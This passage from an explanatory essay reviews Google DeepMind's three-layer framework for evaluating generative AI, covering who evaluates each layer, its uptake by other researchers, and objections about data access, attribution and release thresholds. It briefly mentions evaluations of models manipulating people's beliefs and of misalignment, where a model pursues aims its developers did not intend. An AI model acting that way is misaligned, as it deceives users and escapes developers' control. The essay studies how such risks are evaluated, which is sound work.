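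*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) comes closer to the subject, since economic impact is one of the four dimensions in its review of AI agent evaluations. But the review counts a publication as covering a dimension if it includes a single relevant metric, which requires much less than studying how agents affect an industry. The review also leaves out other generative systems.

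For the human interaction layer, *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* offers at least an informal judgement. It describes a "small but growing" body of research that uses real chat logs or simulated users to study harms that build up over many exchanges. It also cites a finding that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved data from human participants.

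The number of systemic evaluations has grown since 2023. Deezer's figures on synthetic music and the experiment with customer support agents at Alibaba both came after the surveys closed. The share of safety evaluations that are systemic is unknown, and it may well have fallen, because a new benchmark takes far less time to produce than a study of a labour market.

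## Who has used the framework, and what are the objections to it?

Weidinger and colleagues assign responsibility for evaluating each layer to the group with the most suitable knowledge, data or authority. For the systemic layer, where evaluations take a long time, they think governments and other third parties are often best placed.

### The division of labour

Model developers are mainly responsible for evaluating capabilities because they know the most about what they are building and have the most control over it. They remain responsible even though independent auditors also have good reasons to run such tests.

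Application developers, who turn a model into a product, are best placed to study human interaction. They can check whether the product works for different groups of users and in different settings. They can also test some technical parts, because they often add their own filters or train the model further for a particular task.

The third parties at the systemic layer include governments, civic groups, organisations that represent users, and private organisations. Weidinger and colleagues give several reasons for relying on them. A financial regulator or a public health agency knows its field better than a model developer does, and public bodies may have access to public data. Systemic evaluations often last years, which suits institutions that are meant to take a long view. Governments also have a duty to keep the public safe.

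The division is not strict, and Weidinger and colleagues say that public and private bodies share responsibility for safety evaluation as a whole. A company that builds a model and sells a product based on it may have to evaluate both inner layers. Application developers also hold data on how consumers use their products, which according to the paper puts them in "a key position" to evaluate systemic impacts. A company that develops a model and runs a popular chatbot could therefore contribute at every layer.

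### What Google DeepMind did next

Six months after the framework appeared, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) described how Google DeepMind had evaluated its Gemini models. The paper repeats the criticism that evaluators too often test the technology in isolation. It endorses system-level methods that capture societal, economic and environmental impacts, and cites the Stack Overflow study and the exposure estimates by Eloundou and colleagues as examples.

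Google DeepMind's own tests were narrower and focused on "early indicators of potential downstream harm", such as model outputs. Evaluators used automated benchmarks and human testers to check whether Gemini Ultra followed rules on subjects including child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy and harassment. Before the release, a panel of senior staff learned how to interpret the upcoming results. This linked the tests to a decision, but most of them were at the capability layer.

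Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues add that product teams monitor user feedback and release products gradually to track "use, abuse and impact". Such records could support a systemic evaluation, but the report gives no results from one. It also refers to the 2023 proposal that different actors divide up the work, so the framework gave the company a reason to concentrate on the model as well as a reason to look beyond it.

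Google's more recent safety documents deal mainly with severe risks. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers those that may arise from a model's "high-impact capabilities", and complements the company's other safety practices. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas: weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The work on manipulation is close to the human interaction layer, because Google DeepMind (2026) addresses models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions.

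In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to safety for a newer model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. One finding in the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) is arguably systemic. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components of the work were becoming automated. Google classifies this under loss of control, but the DeepMind framework places the effect of AI adoption on productivity at the systemic layer, and the pace of research in an organisation is a similar thing to measure.

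These documents report mainly on severe risks from model capabilities, so they can't show whether Google also studies its models' effects on jobs, public trust or the environment. The company may do such work elsewhere or keep it private.

In a 2024 update on responsible AI, Google names "Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems", a 2023 taxonomy, as an influence on its pre-launch risk assessments. Weidinger and colleagues drew on the same taxonomy for their own list of harms. A category of harm that appears in both a Google assessment and the DeepMind framework is therefore poor evidence that the framework influenced the assessment, since both may have taken it from the taxonomy.

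### Uptake by other researchers

Outside Google, citing the framework is different from organising a paper around it, and both are different from carrying out an evaluation because of it.

Citation is the easiest form of use to find. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) summarises the framework's three layers to support its argument that safety depends on the user. It compares safety scores that ignore who is asking with scores that consider a specific user's profile. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* cites the DeepMind survey as evidence that most evaluations assess single answers to researchers' prompts. Both papers are mainly about effects on individual users, so neither adds much on the systemic layer.

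Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) use the layers for a different purpose in *Position*, which is about human label variation, the legitimate disagreement among people who label data for AI systems. Two annotators may prefer different answers because one values brevity and the other detail. Developers commonly combine such judgements into a single label, but Xu and colleagues argue that they should preserve the differences.

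One paper draws explicitly on DeepMind's framework, which it summarises in an appendix. It divides the history of language technology into three stages and matches each to one of the framework's layers. Evaluators of early systems tested technical components, evaluators in the web era paid more attention to users, and evaluators of chatbots now need to consider systemic impact.

The match is loose, however. Weidinger and colleagues say that the layers have no chronological order, and they found in a survey that evaluators in 2023 still worked overwhelmingly at the capability layer. The last stage is therefore better read as a goal than as current practice. Xu and colleagues also place research on bias at the human interaction layer, whereas evaluators using the DeepMind framework can detect stereotypes from a model's outputs alone.

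*Position* proposes that developers recruit more representative annotators for training data and publish each annotator's choices. It cites research on two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error. This is relevant to the feedback from society to models that the DeepMind framework describes, because discarding a minority's judgements removes them from what the model learns. However, *Position* only argues for how datasets should be built and reports no new experiments.

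*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) adapts the framework to AI agents in the workplace. It keeps the three layers but expands the first to include the agents, their goals and the environment in which they act. The human interaction layer covers how workers deal with the agents, and the systemic layer covers consequences beyond an individual task. The extension is sensible because an agent that can change files or send messages has more ways to cause harm than a model that only answers questions. The resulting map of risks can help evaluators decide what to measure.

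The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) comes closest to a systemic evaluation prompted by the DeepMind paper. It explicitly aims to narrow the gap that Weidinger and colleagues identified at the level of broader systems. It is meant to assess a society's vulnerability and resilience to the risks of advanced AI. For example, two countries might face the same number of fake videos, but one might have trusted broadcasters that can quickly correct them. An evaluator could examine that difference before any harm occurs. The framework provides only the method, so someone still has to apply it to a particular society.

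It is hard to find completed systemic evaluations that were clearly done because of the DeepMind framework. Weidinger and colleagues were already citing early versions of some of the best-known examples, the Stack Overflow and customer support studies, in October 2023, so in those cases the economists influenced the framework.

Weidinger has also continued the argument with co-authors from universities, Microsoft Research, Hugging Face and Anthropic. Their paper, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, calls for evaluators to keep refining their metrics and for the field to establish evaluation institutions and norms. The paper shows that some of the same concerns have wider support, but it isn't independent uptake because Weidinger is its first author.

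### Can developers leave the systemic layer to others?

There is little published criticism that refers to the framework by name, apart from the complaint by Reuel and colleagues that the taxonomy is too narrow. The objections discussed here are inferences from the DeepMind paper, supported in places by work on related subjects.

The division of labour could give developers an excuse not to evaluate systemic impacts. If governments and civic groups are best placed to do so, a developer can leave the work to them while withholding the data they need. This concern is realistic because the 2024 report mentions the division of labour while explaining the company's own priorities.

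Access to data is already a problem. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* notes that logs of real conversations are often proprietary and hard to obtain. An education ministry could survey pupils about chatbots and compare exam results, but without such logs it would not know what the pupils had asked or how often. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what developers disclose about some subjects, such as the working conditions of data labellers.

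Separate evaluators may also miss how the layers interact. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, describes a recurring problem in safety science in which engineers and social scientists study either the technical or the social side of a system and neglect how the two interact. DeepMind's division of roles could reproduce this problem if, for example, a developer tested outputs and a government tracked employment, but nobody connected their results. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to integrate results from all the layers, but their section on roles doesn't assign that job to anyone.

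The best reply is that outsiders should lead this work even if developers are willing to do it. A company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own effects on society, and it may lack the expertise. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy) criticises the habit of asking an unrepresentative group of technical experts to address societal concerns about their own products. It calls the neglect of experts in sociotechnical systems and system safety "a recipe for disaster".

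It would be better for developers to supply data and outsiders to analyse it. A partial precedent exists at the human interaction layer, where researchers combined millions of ChatGPT conversation logs with repeated surveys of the same users to study emotional well-being. Similar data could help labour economists see which tasks people hand over to AI, if developers protected users' privacy.

This reply addresses the objection to outside evaluators but not the objection about data. Weidinger and colleagues recognise that application developers hold useful records, but their division of roles doesn't require developers to share them. As a result, outside evaluators often can't carry out the evaluations they are responsible for.

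### Who can act on a systemic finding?

Another objection is that broad social effects are so hard to attribute to one model that nobody can act on the results. Suppose ten companies offer equally popular chatbots, which together reduce posting on a public forum by 20%. If one company withdrew its chatbot, most of its users would probably switch to another, and posting would barely recover. Each company could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

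But action doesn't always require a single culprit. Governments limit exhaust emissions from all new cars without tracing anyone's asthma to a particular driver. Similarly, a government could set rules for all ten chatbots or help to fund the forum. This is an argument for giving public bodies a leading role at the systemic layer, since one developer can't regulate its competitors.

Other organisations can act too. Deezer excluded AI-generated tracks from its recommendations without needing to know which music generator had caused the most harm. Many systemic effects are also local enough to identify who makes the relevant decisions. A hospital can stop using a tool that makes care worse, and a data centre operator can change how the centre uses water.

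Weidinger and colleagues argue that even complex interactions between the layers are often within developers' control. This is plausible for product design. A programming assistant could offer to publish useful answers in an open archive, which would replace some of the knowledge lost from public forums. The argument is much less plausible for wages across an occupation, where employers make most of the relevant decisions.

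*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* suggests starting instead with the needs of the whole system and using them to set requirements for its parts. For example, a hospital might decide that doctors must be able to check every AI-written summary of a patient's history. It could then require the software to link each statement to the original record. This gives the developer something specific to build without waiting for a measurable rise in medical errors.

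The objection remains strong when a developer is deciding whether to release a model much like its rivals'. Evidence that existing chatbots have damaged a public resource is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that one company's restraint would help.

### When should a finding delay or stop a release?

The framework sets no threshold at which a systemic finding should affect a release, so it gives no way to decide whether, for example, a 15% fall in posts on Stack Overflow should have delayed the next version of ChatGPT. A developer could commission and publish an excellent study without changing anything it does.

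Weidinger and colleagues insist that evaluation "must have real consequences". They want results to reach decision-makers in time to influence their decisions, and they want well-staffed teams, separate from the developers, to be accountable for the evaluations. They also want organisations that deploy AI to be able to delay or stop a release, or suspend a system already in use until they have resolved any concerns.

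They leave others to set the threshold, but argue that a legitimate one must come from adequate institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or fair deliberation that centres the people who may be affected. They also expect acceptable levels of performance to differ between uses.

This is a reasonable defence. The programmers who stopped posting on Stack Overflow often had faster ways to get answers, while some of the harm fell on people who would have searched the archive later. Weighing one group against the other is a political judgement, and a percentage chosen by Google DeepMind would have lacked the legitimacy that the paper requires.

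The company has nevertheless set capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework, and Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". By the standard of the 2023 paper, decisions that affect large groups of people need a source of legitimacy beyond the company's own judgement.

Capability thresholds are also easier to apply because a developer can test whether a model has reached one before release. At that stage, a systemic threshold could apply only to a forecast. After release, it could determine whether the system stays in use or reaches more people.

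Even a legitimate threshold could distort behaviour. If a rule limited the share of detectable synthetic content on a platform, for instance, some companies might make their content harder to detect. Weidinger and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and propose keeping some evaluations secret from developers. That works for test prompts but not for public data such as national employment statistics.

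*Unsafe at any AUC* points out that other fields with high safety demands have clear metrics for deciding whether a technology is fit for a particular purpose, and asks how AI could develop a similar basis for such decisions. Staged releases are one possibility. For example, an education authority could introduce a writing assistant in 50 schools. Before seeing any results, it would agree with teachers and parents not to expand the programme if pupils' unaided writing falls behind a comparison group's by more than a set amount.
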